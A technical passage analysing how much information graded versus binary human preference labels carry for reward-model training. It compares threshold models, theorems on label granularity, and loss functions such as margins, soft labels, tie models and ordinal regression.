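To calculate it, take the probability of each label, P_j, and its rate of change with the true strength, P_j′. The information is the sum of (P_j′)²/P_j over all the labels. In the ordered probit, write a_j = (c_j − d)/s for the distance from the true strength to threshold j in units of noise, and φ for the height of the standard bell curve. The probability of label j is Φ(a_j) − Φ(a_{j−1}), so its rate of change is [φ(a_{j−1}) − φ(a_j)]/s. The information is then

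$$I(d) = \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\left[\varphi(a_{j-1}) - \varphi(a_j)\right]^2}{\Phi(a_j) - \Phi(a_{j-1})}$$

The continuous judgement has information 1/s², so the sum is the share of that information that the label retains. For a binary label with its threshold at zero, the share is φ(d/s)² / [Φ(d/s)Φ(−d/s)]. At a strength of zero, this is 2/π, or about 64%.

With more categories, the share of information retained depends on where the thresholds lie. Cox (1957) posed the general problem of how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for the normal distribution. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, credit him with the result on grouping the normal curve and cite it alongside similar work on estimating means, classifying cases and testing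 for trends.

*Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (Cabral Farias and Brossier, 2013) gives a formula for the lost information that makes the best thresholds easier to find. When the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the lost information equals the mean squared error from replacing each judgement with the average judgement in its category. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes, 2018) calculates the smallest possible value of that error for up to 16 categories. Subtracting this value from 1 gives the shares of information kept, shown below, which apply when the true strength is close to zero.

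| Categories | Best thresholds, in units of noise | Information kept | Labels equal to 100 continuous judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% | 123 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% | 113 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 92% | 109 |
| 7 | ±0.28, ±0.87, ±1.61 | 96% | 105 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few categories. Going from two categories to three saves about 34 of every 157 labels, while going from five to seven saves four of every 109. Evenly spaced thresholds keep almost as much information as the best possible spacing. With eight categories, Cabral Farias and Brossier find that even spacing keeps 96.4% of the information and the best spacing keeps 96.5%. The running scale keeps 92% near zero because its outer thresholds are too far out to help much there.

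But annotators don't choose their thresholds to maximise information. With two equally good responses, the best three-level scale would produce ties in 46% of judgements, while the tie band fitted to Cattelan's students would produce them in about 12%. When the gap is near zero, the narrower band keeps about 71% of the information, compared with 81% for the best scale. That should make standard errors about 5% smaller than with binary choices. In Cattelan's two fits to the student data, they were 4% to 7% smaller when the model included ties than when it divided them equally between the universities. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the students followed the model, because the standard errors are calculated by assuming the model is correct.

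How much information a binary label loses also depends on the shape of the noise. With logistic noise, the label keeps 75% of the information when the gap is near zero. With Laplace noise, which is sharply peaked, Cabral Farias and Brossier find that a binary label loses nothing if its threshold is at the true value. A researcher who doesn't know the shape of the noise therefore can't say exactly how much information a binary label loses.

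Making preferences stronger changes the comparison far more than switching between these shapes does. The next table applies the formula to binary labels and the seven-level scale from earlier, with Gaussian noise of 1.

| True strength | Kept by a binary label | Kept by a seven-level label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 92% |
| 1 | 44% | 92% |
| 1.2 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 13% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 27% |

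A researcher who knows the noise and thresholds needs 100 continuous judgements, about 110 seven-level labels or 270 binary labels to estimate the running example's strength of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.1. At a strength of 4, even the seven-level scale loses most of the information, because nearly every label is +3.

A binary question with its threshold at the true strength would still keep 64% of the information. Cabral Farias and Brossier propose moving the thresholds towards the current estimate as measurements arrive. For preferences, this would mean asking whether A is better than B by more than some stated amount, which is useful only if annotators can judge that amount. These figures apply to estimating preference strength for a single pair. Whether finer labels help a model that learns from many pairs is a different problem, and theorems about it reach different conclusions.

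### Why some noise helps

Noise always makes a continuous measurement worse, but binary labels need some noise to reveal the strength of a preference, because strength appears only in how often annotators choose the worse response. The table gives the information per label for a pair with a strength of 1, in the same units for every row.

| Noise | Flips | Binary label | Seven-level label | Continuous judgement |
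|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0002 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 5 | 42% | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.04 |

With noise of 0.2, a thousand binary labels would almost certainly all favour A, whether the strength were 1 or 10. With a strength of 1 and noise of 1, about 159 of the thousand would favour B, and the researcher could estimate the strength with a standard error of about 0.05. If the noise rose to 5, the choices would be close to random and the standard error would rise to 0.20. For this strength, binary labels are most informative at a noise level of about 0.63, where annotators choose the worse response around 6% of the time.

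Lowering the noise to 0.2 still makes the seven-level label more informative, because judgements occasionally cross the thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5. If the noise falls to 0.1, almost every label is +1 and the information drops to about 0.0015. The useful amount of noise therefore depends on the distance to the nearest threshold.

All these figures apply when the researcher knows how large the noise is and the flips are independent. If all the annotators misunderstand a prompt in the same way, a hundred labels give little more information than one.

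When there are no flips, fitting methods fail because the estimates grow without limit. Cattelan notes that a player who wins every match gets an infinite estimated strength in the standard models, since raising the estimate always improves the fit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models with learned thresholds. If every reward gap falls inside the interval for its label, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the training loss, so there is no best finite solution. They prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds. When the labels contain little noise, the size of the fitted thresholds then depends largely on the penalty, so it isn't a good measure of how consistently people judge.

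In most preference data, each pair gets too few labels to count how often the judgement flips, so a reward model has to learn from disagreements among similar pairs instead. This works if the pairs it groups together have similar true strengths. Otherwise, it will treat the differences in strength as noise.

### Conditions for fitting and testing the continuous model

A researcher can fit a continuous noise model only if the labels have independent noise, the answers vary, and the unit is fixed, usually by setting the noise to 1. Comparing responses from different pairs also requires a chain of comparisons that links them. For example, Cattelan notes that pairwise results from two beverage studies can be combined only if at least one drink appears in both.

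A good fit tests the model only if some other pattern of labels would have fitted badly. Counting the free proportions in the data and the unknowns in the model shows when a bad fit is possible.

| Labels | One pair, labelled many times | Several linked pairs with equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | One proportion and one unknown, so the model always fits | Tests whether strengths add up along a chain |
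| Three levels | Two proportions and two unknowns (strength and tie threshold), so the model always fits | Also tests whether the tie threshold is the same for every pair |
| Seven levels | Six proportions and four unknowns if thresholds are symmetric, which leaves two checks | Also tests whether all the thresholds stay fixed, and whether noise really is equal |

If the seven-level thresholds don't have to be symmetric, the model has six unknowns for one pair and again fits perfectly. The thresholds can move to match any observed proportions, so the model would fit equally well with logistic noise or almost any other continuous distribution. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the noise is Gaussian.

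The number of checks on the model grows quickly when several pairs are linked. Cattelan's six universities form 15 pairs but need only five strengths, since one university serves as the zero point, so binary choices would leave ten checks. Recording ties doubles the number of proportions to 30 and adds one threshold, which leaves 24 checks. The model also fails most clearly on ties. For Milan against Barcelona, it predicts too few ties by about ten percentage points, while the sampling error is only about two points. Splitting the ties between the universities would have hidden this failure.

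Binary labels are a weak test of the shape of the noise, even when the compared pairs form a loop. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 88.5% of the time, and B to C equally often. They should then prefer A to C 99.2% of the time with Gaussian noise, and 98.3% under the Bradley–Terry model. Even if both 88.5% figures were exact, it would take around 900 labels comparing A with C for the difference between the predictions to reach two standard errors. A clear mismatch with either prediction would also be hard to interpret, because the noise might differ between pairs, or the strength of the preference for A over C might not equal the sum of the other two strengths.

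Testing whether some pairs are noisier than others requires finer labels than estimating their strengths does. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) shows that when a single threshold sits at the centre of a bell curve, widening the curve leaves a 50% probability on each side. Binary labels on two equally good responses therefore carry no information about noise. Cabral Farias and Brossier find that if the strength is known and the single threshold is in the best position, a binary measurement keeps 30% of the information about the noise level. Four categories keep 65% and eight keep 89%. For information about strength, four categories keep 88% and eight keep 97%.

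Seven-level labels can be used to test whether noise is equal across pairs, but only if the thresholds stay fixed across pairs and each pair, or each group of similar pairs, has many labels. Even then, unexpectedly many −3 labels might come from lapses in attention or from noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Finding out whether a few annotators are responsible requires repeated labels from the same people.

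NVIDIA's datasets satisfy few of these conditions within a prompt. HelpSteer2 has no loops of comparisons between different responses, and HelpSteer3 has only one, so researchers have almost no way to check whether strengths add up. The three to five labels per pair are too few to estimate that pair's noise. Researchers can still fit a continuous model to these data by using a reward model to link the prompts, but if the predictions are wrong, they may not be able to tell from the labels alone whether the reward model or the noise assumptions are at fault.

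## Why theorems disagree on whether finer labels help

When the noise and thresholds are known, merging categories can't add information about a pair's strength. But reward models and rankings learn from many pairs at once, usually by simpler rules that don't model the thresholds. Two papers prove theorems about such rules and reach opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues (ICML 2025) prove that graded labels never do worse than binary labels on a standard measure of overfitting. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that reducing graded labels to their direction gives more accurate rankings once there are enough labels. Each result rests on an assumption about how annotators choose a level of strength. The two assumptions can't both hold for the same graded labels across pairs of different strengths, and the threshold model satisfies neither.

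### Labels as estimates of a population share

Liu and colleagues start from the preference probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers response A to response B. They treat each annotator as a random member of that population and give every label a number between 0 and 1. On a binary scale, B is 0 and A is 1. A tie is 0.5, and a five-level scale might use 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their one assumption is that the average label Z for a pair equals the preference probability, whichever scale the annotators use:

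$$E[Z \mid \text{pair}] = p$$

They describe this as no stricter than the usual assumption about binary labels. That is correct for a binary scale, because the average label is the share of annotators who choose A. On a graded scale, the assumption also restricts how people choose between the levels.

Their justification is the "wisdom of the crowd". At a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. The analogy is loose because Galton's competitors all estimated the same quantity and could write down any number. Annotators usually report how strongly they prefer an answer, not what share of the population prefers it, and they have only a few options to choose from.

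Labels that satisfy the assumption are easy to construct. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and the scale allows ties. The value 0.8 lies between the codes for a tie and for A, so the average is right if 40% of annotators report a tie and 60% choose A: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. For any two codes on either side of p, the higher one needs a probability of

$$\frac{p - z_{\text{low}}}{z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}}}$$

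and the lower one takes the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that every set of label probabilities that satisfies the assumption is a mixture of such two-point cases. On the three-level scale, the only other two-point case for this pair is 80% for A and 20% for B, with no ties. Mixing the two cases equally gives 70% for A, 20% ties and 10% for B. Ties can never exceed 40%.

The construction depends on annotators giving different answers. If they all knew that the share was 0.8 and chose the nearest code, they would all answer A, and the average would be 1. They could produce the right average if each had a cut-off for calling A better, and these cut-offs were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Then 60% of annotators would have a cut-off below 0.8 and choose A, and the others would report a tie.

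### Why unbiased graded labels overfit less

Liu and colleagues compare two scales by asking whether adding noise to the finer label, without changing its average, could produce the coarser one. If so, they call the finer label a hierarchical expectation of the coarser label. In the 80% example, replacing every tie with a coin flip between A and B would divide the 40% of ties evenly. This would add 20 percentage points each to A and B, giving the binary split of 80% to 20%.

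Binary labels are always the coarsest in this sense, and a label equal to p itself is always the finest. The number of options alone doesn't determine how the labels between these two rank. If annotators use only the two ends of a five-level scale, their labels are binary, so a three-level scale with some ties is finer.

The training loss gives this comparison its force. If a reward model predicts that A wins with probability q, its cross-entropy loss on the label Z is

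$$\ell(Z, q) = -Z\log q - (1-Z)\log(1-q)$$

For a fixed prediction, the loss is linear in the label Z, so the average loss depends only on the average label. All scales that satisfy the assumption therefore have the same expected loss, and with unlimited data the same reward model would minimise it. Finer labels can help only when data is limited.

Liu and colleagues measure that advantage by Rademacher complexity, which reflects how easily a set of candidate models can fit noise. Imagine attaching a random sign, +1 or −1, to each of n training comparisons. For each set of signs, search the candidates for the model with the largest signed total of losses. Averaging this maximum over all the signs and possible datasets, and dividing by n, gives the complexity:

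$$R = \frac{1}{n}\,E\left[\max_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i\,\ell(Z_i, h_i)\right]$$

ε_i is the random sign and h_i is model h's prediction for comparison i. If, for almost any set of signs, some candidate has losses that match it, the candidates are flexible enough to match chance patterns in the training labels too.

A case with one comparison and two candidate models shows the effect of ties. One model gives A an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. With a binary label, the model that favors the labeled winner has a loss of 0.22 and the other has a loss of 1.61. A positive sign selects the larger loss and a negative sign the smaller, so the complexity is half the difference, or 0.69. When the label is a tie, both models have the same loss, so the complexity is zero. If 40% of labels are ties, the complexity falls to 0.42.

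Liu and colleagues prove the general result using Jensen's inequality. For given signs and a given model, the signed total is a straight-line function of the labels, so the largest total over all models is a convex function of the labels. By Jensen's inequality, adding noise that leaves the labels' averages unchanged cannot lower the average of a convex function. Binary labels are unbiased graded labels plus noise of this kind, so their complexity is at least as high as that of the graded labels. The same argument covers hinge loss and direct preference optimisation.

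Complexity matters because it appears in a standard limit on how far performance on new data can fall short of performance in training. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate model satisfies

$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2R + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The usual form of this bound also requires the loss to be bounded, and cross-entropy is bounded only if reward gaps are. A smaller bound on the possible damage from overfitting does not guarantee a better model, and the theorem does not quantify the improvement. It also compares equal numbers of labels, although graded labels may take longer to collect.

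Low complexity is useful only if the labels still indicate the right answer. If annotators called every pair a tie, the complexity in the two-model case would be zero, and the reward model would learn nothing from the labels. The unbiasedness assumption rules this out, so the theorem's practical value depends on that assumption. The experiments in the same paper can't test the assumption because they generate labels by the two-point construction.

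### Levels that add only noise

Xu and colleagues consider labels from −K to K with no zero, so every label has a direction and one of K levels of strength. In their model, the probability of label k is

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{N}\exp\big[f(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,d) + w(|k|)\big]$$

where d is the true preference strength and N makes the probabilities add up to 1. The function f rises with strength and is symmetric about zero, so that f(−d) = −f(d). The function w sets how common each level is. With f(d) = d/2, the directions of the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and another choice of f gives Thurstone's.

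The exponential of a sum is a product, so the formula splits into two factors. Label +2 has probability p × q_2 and label −2 has probability (1 − p) × q_2, where q_2 is the overall share of labels at level 2. The true strength affects p but not q_2, so once we know which response an annotator prefers, the reported level adds no information about the pair.

Xu and colleagues then apply a counting algorithm, which adds up the labels for a pair and picks A if the total is positive. A +2 counts twice as much as a +1, but after binarisation every label counts as +1 or −1. To rank many items, the algorithm adds up each item's labels against all the others.

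The reliability of the total depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared mean of a label divided by its variance. Write m for 2p − 1, the mean of a binary label, and S for the signal-to-noise ratio of the level on its own, ignoring direction. The ratios for a label are

$$\text{binary: } \frac{m^2}{1 - m^2} \qquad\qquad \text{graded: } \frac{m^2}{1/S + 1 - m^2}$$

If annotators use more than one level, 1/S is positive and the graded ratio is lower.

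With two levels, the ratio S can't fall below 8. It equals 8 when two-thirds of labels are at level 1 and one-third at level 2, which gives a mean level of 4/3 and a variance of 2/9. For the running example, p is 0.885 and m is 0.770. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1.46 for a binary label and 1.11 for a graded one. If the totals followed a bell curve, the graded count would need about 31% more labels to be equally reliable.

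That approximation is poor for rare errors, so Xu and colleagues prove their main theorem from how fast the probability of a wrong total shrinks as labels are added. In the running example, each extra label eventually multiplies that probability by about 0.64 with binarised labels and 0.68 with graded ones. By this more accurate measure, graded labelling needs about 14% more labels to make errors equally rare. The total stops favouring A only when at least half the binarised labels favour B, but a third of the graded labels can be enough if those are all −2 and the rest are +1.

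More levels can make the problem worse. With K levels, the smallest possible S is 4K/(K − 1)², which is 3 for three levels and 0.65 for eight. If stronger labels are never more common than weaker ones, the minimum rises to 3.84 for three levels and 0.96 for eight. The theorem extends to rankings of many items, where error is the share of item pairs in the wrong order.

Binarisation does better than grading only when there are enough labels, and the number required depends on the pair and the pattern of levels. With two labels for the running pair, the binarised total favours A 78% of the time. The graded total favours A 83% of the time, because the levels break some draws. The theorem counts a draw as a failure, but if a coin toss settled draws, both methods would be right 88.5% of the time.

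The result is about the counting algorithm and doesn't show that binary labels contain more information. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, a maximum-likelihood fit to the graded labels would ignore the levels and do exactly as well as a fit to the binary ones. Counting does worse on graded labels because it gives a +2 twice the weight of a +1, although both are equally good evidence for A.

### The same scale under two models

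In the threshold model, by contrast, a stronger label is better evidence, because a judgement far above zero is unlikely unless A really is better. The table compares the two models for the running pair on a scale with two strength levels and no tie. With thresholds at zero and ±1.64, a third of the labels are strong in both models, and 88.5% of the labels favour A in both.

| | Xu and colleagues' formula | Threshold model |
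|---|---|---|
| +2 | 29.5% | 33.1% |
| +1 | 59.0% | 55.4% |
| −1 | 7.7% | 11.3% |
| −2 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the sum of three graded labels picks B | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| Chance that the majority of three binary labels picks B | 3.7% | 3.7% |

(A coin toss settles draws in the last two rows.)

The models differ most in how often annotators strongly prefer the worse response. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, +2 is 7.7 times as common as −2, and the ratio of +1 to −1 is the same. In the threshold model, +2 is about 145 times as common as −2, and +1 is about 5 times as common as −1. With many labels per pair, the graded count needs about 20% fewer labels than the binary count in the threshold model, but 14% more under the formula.

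The best weight for a label is the logarithm of its ratio. Under the formula, +1 and +2 should have equal weight, as they do after binarisation. In the threshold model, +2 should have about three times the weight of +1. Counting +2 as twice +1 therefore gives it too much weight under the formula and too little in the threshold model.

Xu and colleagues open with a case where one user strongly prefers item 1 and another slightly prefers item 2. Binary labels give a tie. Under the formula, the extra strength of the first user's preference is no evidence for item 1, although most people would say that the graded labels favour it.

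To motivate the formula, they show that large differences are rarer than small ones in basketball scores from the NBA's 2023–24 season, in film ratings, and in ratings that GPT-4 gave to chatbot answers. These counts support the assumption that strong labels are less common, but they don't show that the level is independent of the true gap, because the threshold model also makes strong labels rare when most pairs are close. In basketball, independence would have two implausible consequences. A strong team would beat a weak one by the same average margin as in games between equal teams, and the weak team's rare wins would be as large as the strong team's usual ones.

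The formula is more reasonable where disagreement comes from differences in taste, as with the two poems, because readers in the minority may feel as strongly as those in the majority. But it still requires the pattern of levels to be the same in both directions and for every pair. This excludes cases like the chat update with tidier answers but some serious errors, where the majority favours one response and the total strength favours the other, however many labels there are.

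### Testing the unbiasedness assumption

Liu and colleagues' assumption requires the average label in the running example to be 0.885 on any graded scale, the same as with binary labels. The next table gives the averages in the threshold model. The three-level scale has a tie band of ±0.5, and the seven-level scale is the running scale with equally spaced codes from 0 to 1.

| True strength | Preference probability | Average, three levels | Average, seven levels |
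|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.671 | 0.583 |
| 1.2 | 0.885 | 0.857 | 0.698 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.821 |

The assumption holds only when the two responses are equally good. With three levels, 19.7% of annotators report a tie on the running pair. If they had to choose, 12.7% of all annotators would move from a tie to A and 7.1% to B. Coding a tie as 0.5 treats them as evenly divided, which pulls the average towards the middle. The error is larger with seven levels because the most common label, +1, is coded as only 0.67, even though the small preference for A that it represents is compatible with nearly everyone preferring A.

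If the thresholds stay fixed, binarisation is the only coding of the labels that satisfies the assumption for all pairs. The average label is the lowest code plus a weighted sum of the curves Φ(d − c_j), one for each threshold c_j. It equals Φ(d) at every strength only if all the weight is on a threshold at zero, which means that labels below zero have code 0 and labels above zero have code 1. Binarisation is also the only such coding under Xu and colleagues' formula, because any intermediate codes pull the average of an unequal pair towards the middle by an amount that depends on p.

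This bias changes the size of the reward gap but doesn't reverse the preference if the codes and thresholds are symmetric, because the average label then stays above 0.5 whenever A is better. With enough labels, minimising cross-entropy makes σ(reward gap) equal the average label. The pair in the running example would get a gap of 2.04 from binary labels, 1.79 from three levels and 0.84 from seven. If a developer combined binary and seven-level datasets, the same difference in quality would have two different target reward gaps.

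The lower complexity of graded labels might still be worth this bias when data are scarce. Liu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off when one model is trained on soft labels from another. Errors in the labeling model add bias, but its probabilities vary less than sampled labels. Their theorem for annotators avoids the trade-off only by assuming zero bias.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that methods treating levels as probabilities do not model how people assign the levels. Liu and colleagues propose defining labels by population shares, which partly answers this objection by changing the annotator's task. On the seven-level scale, annotators who followed such an instruction and gave unbiased two-point answers would label the running pair +2 in 69% of cases and +3 in 31%. The threshold model gives 29% and 10%.

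### Observations that separate the cases

A user can compare the assumptions by collecting repeated labels on the same pairs and giving randomly chosen annotators different scales.

| What to compare | Liu and colleagues' assumption | Xu and colleagues' formula | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coded label and the share choosing A on a binary scale | Equal for every pair | Graded average nearer 0.5 | Graded average nearer 0.5 |
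| Strength of labels for the more and less popular response | Not fixed | Same | Weaker for the less popular response |
| Strength of labels for the preferred response as agreement rises | Not fixed | No change | Rises |

Comparing scales takes few labels if the bias is large. For the running pair in the threshold model, the difference between seven-level and binary labels would reach two standard errors with about 15 annotators on each scale. With three levels instead of seven, that would take nearly 900 annotators on each.

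If the averages match across pairs of different strengths, Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to a reward model trained on the coded labels. If they don't match but strength is unrelated to agreement, Xu and colleagues' result is a reason to binarise before counting. If strength rises with agreement, neither theorem applies, and a method that learns the thresholds is a better starting point.

Existing data count against Xu and colleagues' formula for chatbot comparisons. Meta's reward model for Llama 2 agreed with annotators more often when they recorded a stronger preference, but the formula implies equal agreement at every recorded strength. The data don't favor Liu and colleagues' assumption over the threshold model, because both are compatible with annotators giving stronger labels to clearer pairs.

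The strength of minority labels is a more direct test, but it requires unfiltered data. Among 100 labels for the running pair on the two-level scale, the formula predicts about four −2s, while the threshold model would probably produce none, though lapses would add some. NVIDIA's filter would remove this evidence because it keeps minority labels only if they are weak.

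## Training losses for graded labels and the annotator each one assumes

A developer trains a reward model by lowering a loss, which measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Suppose a pair is labelled +2, meaning that the annotator found response A "better", and let g be the reward gap. A developer who ignores preference strength uses the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(g), where log is the natural logarithm. Other approaches change this formula so that a +2 has a different effect from a +1.

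When the slope of the loss is negative, a wider gap between the two scores lowers the loss, so training pushes the scores apart, while a positive slope pulls them together. The table gives the loss and slope for the +2 pair at a small gap of 0.5 and a large gap of 4.

| Approach | Loss for a +2 | Loss and slope at 0.5 | Loss and slope at 4 | Gap where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the strength | −log σ(g) | 0.47, −0.38 | 0.02, −0.02 | None |
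| Margin of 2 | −log σ(g − 2) | 1.70, −0.82 | 0.13, −0.12 | None |
| Weight of 2 | −2 log σ(g) | 0.95, −0.76 | 0.04, −0.04 | None |
| Soft label of 0.85 | −0.85 log σ(g) − 0.15 log σ(−g) | 0.55, −0.23 | 0.62, +0.13 | 1.73 |
| Squared error on the integer | (g − 2)² | 2.25, −3.00 | 4.00, +4.00 | 2 |
| Tie model with a band of ±0.5 | −log σ(g − 0.5) | 0.69, −0.50 | 0.03, −0.03 | None |

### Margins and weights

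Llama 2 subtracted a margin from the reward gap. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, it experimented with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four levels, from "significantly better" down to the lowest. HelpSteer2 tried margins of 3, 2 and 1 for its three levels. In both cases "better" has a margin of 2, so the loss treats a gap of 2 as the plain loss treats a gap of zero. The slope there is still −0.5, so training continues to widen the gap beyond the margin.

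With logistic noise, σ(g − 2) is the probability that the annotator's latent judgement is above 2. The margin loss would therefore suit an annotator who was asked "Is A better by more than 2?", provided the 2 was chosen in advance and the "no" answers were also used in training. It doesn't suit an annotator who chooses from a list of labels, because choosing +2 also means rejecting +3, and the loss doesn't account for that. Label probabilities must add up to 1, but with margins of 1, 2 and 3 in each direction, the six values of σ add up to 0.87 at a gap of zero and 2.57 at a gap of 4.

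Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the strength instead, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. They liken this to sampling strongly labelled pairs more often, so a +2 counts as two independent votes for A. If strength is unrelated to the true gap, as in Xu and colleagues' formula, weighting doesn't change the learned gap for a repeatedly labelled pair, because it multiplies the votes for A and B by the same average amount. In the threshold model, strong labels favour the better response more often than weak ones do, so weighting makes the learned gap too wide.

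A developer could also defend weights without any theory of annotators. If getting a strong preference wrong is worse than getting a weak one wrong, the loss should penalise that error more, and the weights then reflect the developer's priorities. Someone still has to decide whether a "much better" matters three times as much as a "slightly better".

### Soft labels and squared error

A soft label replaces the annotator's choice with a probability p. In terms of the reward gap, the cross-entropy loss is

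$$-p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$$

and its slope is σ(g) − p. Training widens the gap until the model's probability reaches p, then stops. Afsharrad and colleagues credit this use of graded labels to Gunter and colleagues (2024), and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four levels. A +2 with p = 0.85 has a target gap of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. Even the strongest label has a target of only 2.94.

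These targets would be right if 85% of people agreed with the direction of a typical "better" label. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption, unbiasedness. A developer could check the values by showing the same pairs to new annotators and counting how often they agree with the original labels. The agreement rates for Llama 2 are 10 to 18 percentage points below the example values, but some of the shortfall may come from errors by the reward model.

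Squared error treats +2 as a measurement of the gap, so it is the right loss for an annotator who reports the true gap plus noise that averages zero and is equally large for every pair. Equal steps between labels must also represent equal differences in preference. This is awkward for HelpSteer's scale, which has no zero, because the step from −1 to +1 counts as twice the step from +1 to +2.

The regression models in the HelpSteer2 experiments avoid that problem because they don't fit the preference labels. They predict ratings of single responses, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the reward gap is the difference between two predicted ratings. But the ratings have their own rounding problem. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

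### Ties

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies Rao and Kupper's tie model to the reward gap. A win for A has probability σ(g − c), where c is the tie threshold, and a tie has probability

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2c}-1)\,\sigma(g-c)\,\sigma(-g-c)$$

The model does not distinguish levels of preference strength, so it treats a +2 as a win for A. Its loss for a win is the margin loss with the same margin c for every pair. This margin, unlike the Llama 2 margins, corresponds to a coherent annotator, one who reports a preference only when the latent judgement is more than c from zero.

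The losses differ mainly in how they treat ties, which a binary loss has to discard. With c = 0.5, the slope for a tie is +0.23 at a gap of 0.5 and +0.96 at a gap of 4, so training shrinks the gap to zero. A soft label of 0.5 also shrinks the gap to zero, but its slopes are about half as large, at +0.12 and +0.48.

Davidson's model also has a target of zero for ties, but its loss for a win is steeper at large gaps. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) gives the formula for the probability of a win. Written in terms of the gap g, the loss is log(1 + e^−g + ν e^−g/2), where ν controls how common ties are. If ν is set so that equally good responses tie as often as in the Rao–Kupper example, the slope for a win at a gap of 4 is −0.056, nearly twice Rao and Kupper's. Davidson's annotator still reports some ties when one response is much better,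 so it takes a wider gap to explain a clear win. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a tie model to reward learning but leaves human-labelled ties to future work.

### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues argue that margins, weights and soft labels all lack a model of how people choose a level, and that developers have no principled way to set the constants. They instead treat the reward gap as the strength in an ordered logit and learn the thresholds together with the rewards. Labels from −3 to +3 require six thresholds, ζ₋₃ to ζ₋₁ and ζ₁ to ζ₃. The label 0 covers the interval between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁, and +2 the interval between ζ₂ and ζ₃.

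Their likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label. For a +2,

$$L = -\log\left[\sigma(\zeta_3-g)-\sigma(\zeta_2-g)\right]$$

and the slope simplifies to σ(g − ζ₂) + σ(g − ζ₃) − 1. It is zero when the gap is halfway between the two thresholds. With thresholds at 1.5 and 2.5, the target is 2. The loss at a gap of 0.5 is 1.90 with a slope of −0.61, and at a gap of 4 it is 2.24 with a slope of +0.74. The strongest label has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(g − ζ₃), which is a margin loss with a learned margin and no finite target.

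The all-threshold loss, which they adapt from work by Rennie and Srebro (2005), adds up a separate penalty for each threshold:

$$L = \sum_{\text{thresholds below the label}} -\log\sigma(g-\zeta_l) \;+ \sum_{\text{thresholds above the label}} -\log\sigma(\zeta_l-g)$$

The printed formula puts the labels 0 and +1 in the same interval, so anyone implementing it should take the intervals from the likelihood loss. With the six thresholds of the running scale, a +2 lies above five thresholds and below one. The slope of the loss is −1.55 at a gap of 0.5 and +0.70 at a gap of 4. The target is about 2.44, close to the top of the interval, because five terms push the gap up and only one pushes it down.

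Taken literally, this loss describes an annotator who answers six separate questions of the form "Is A better by more than this amount?", with fresh noise each time, so their answers could contradict each other. But the loss also works for an annotator who follows the ordered logit. Each threshold's term is lowest on average when g equals the true strength, so with enough labels the sum is too.

#### Keeping the thresholds in order

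If two thresholds crossed during training, the likelihood formula would give a negative probability, which has no logarithm. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by learning the distances between thresholds in a form that can't be negative:

$$\zeta_1 = e^{\alpha_1}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \zeta_1 + e^{\alpha_2}, \qquad \zeta_3 = \zeta_2 + e^{\alpha_3}$$

The α values can be any numbers, so standard optimisers can adjust them freely. For example, α₁ = −0.69 and α₂ = α₃ = 0 give thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If an α becomes very negative, two thresholds almost meet and the label between them nearly disappears from the model. The 2010 learning-to-rank paper uses a similar device to keep its tie parameter above 1.

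#### Symmetry

In the symmetric version, each negative threshold mirrors a positive one, as Cattelan also requires. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this for the ordered logit. At gap g, the strongest label for A has probability σ(g − ζ₃). Swapping the two options changes the gap to −g, and the strongest label for B then has probability σ(ζ₋₃ + g). Symmetry requires these probabilities to be equal at every gap. Because σ is strictly increasing, that means ζ₋₃ = −ζ₃. The same argument then applies to the next pair of thresholds inward.

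They also offer an asymmetric version, arguing that people may be more cautious about strongly endorsing a response than strongly criticising it. This argument is weak for pairwise labels, where "A is much better" and "B is much worse" are the same answer. For a given preference, the label's sign depends only on which response came first, so unequal thresholds can represent a bias towards one screen position but not loss aversion. Position may matter a little. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, although Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

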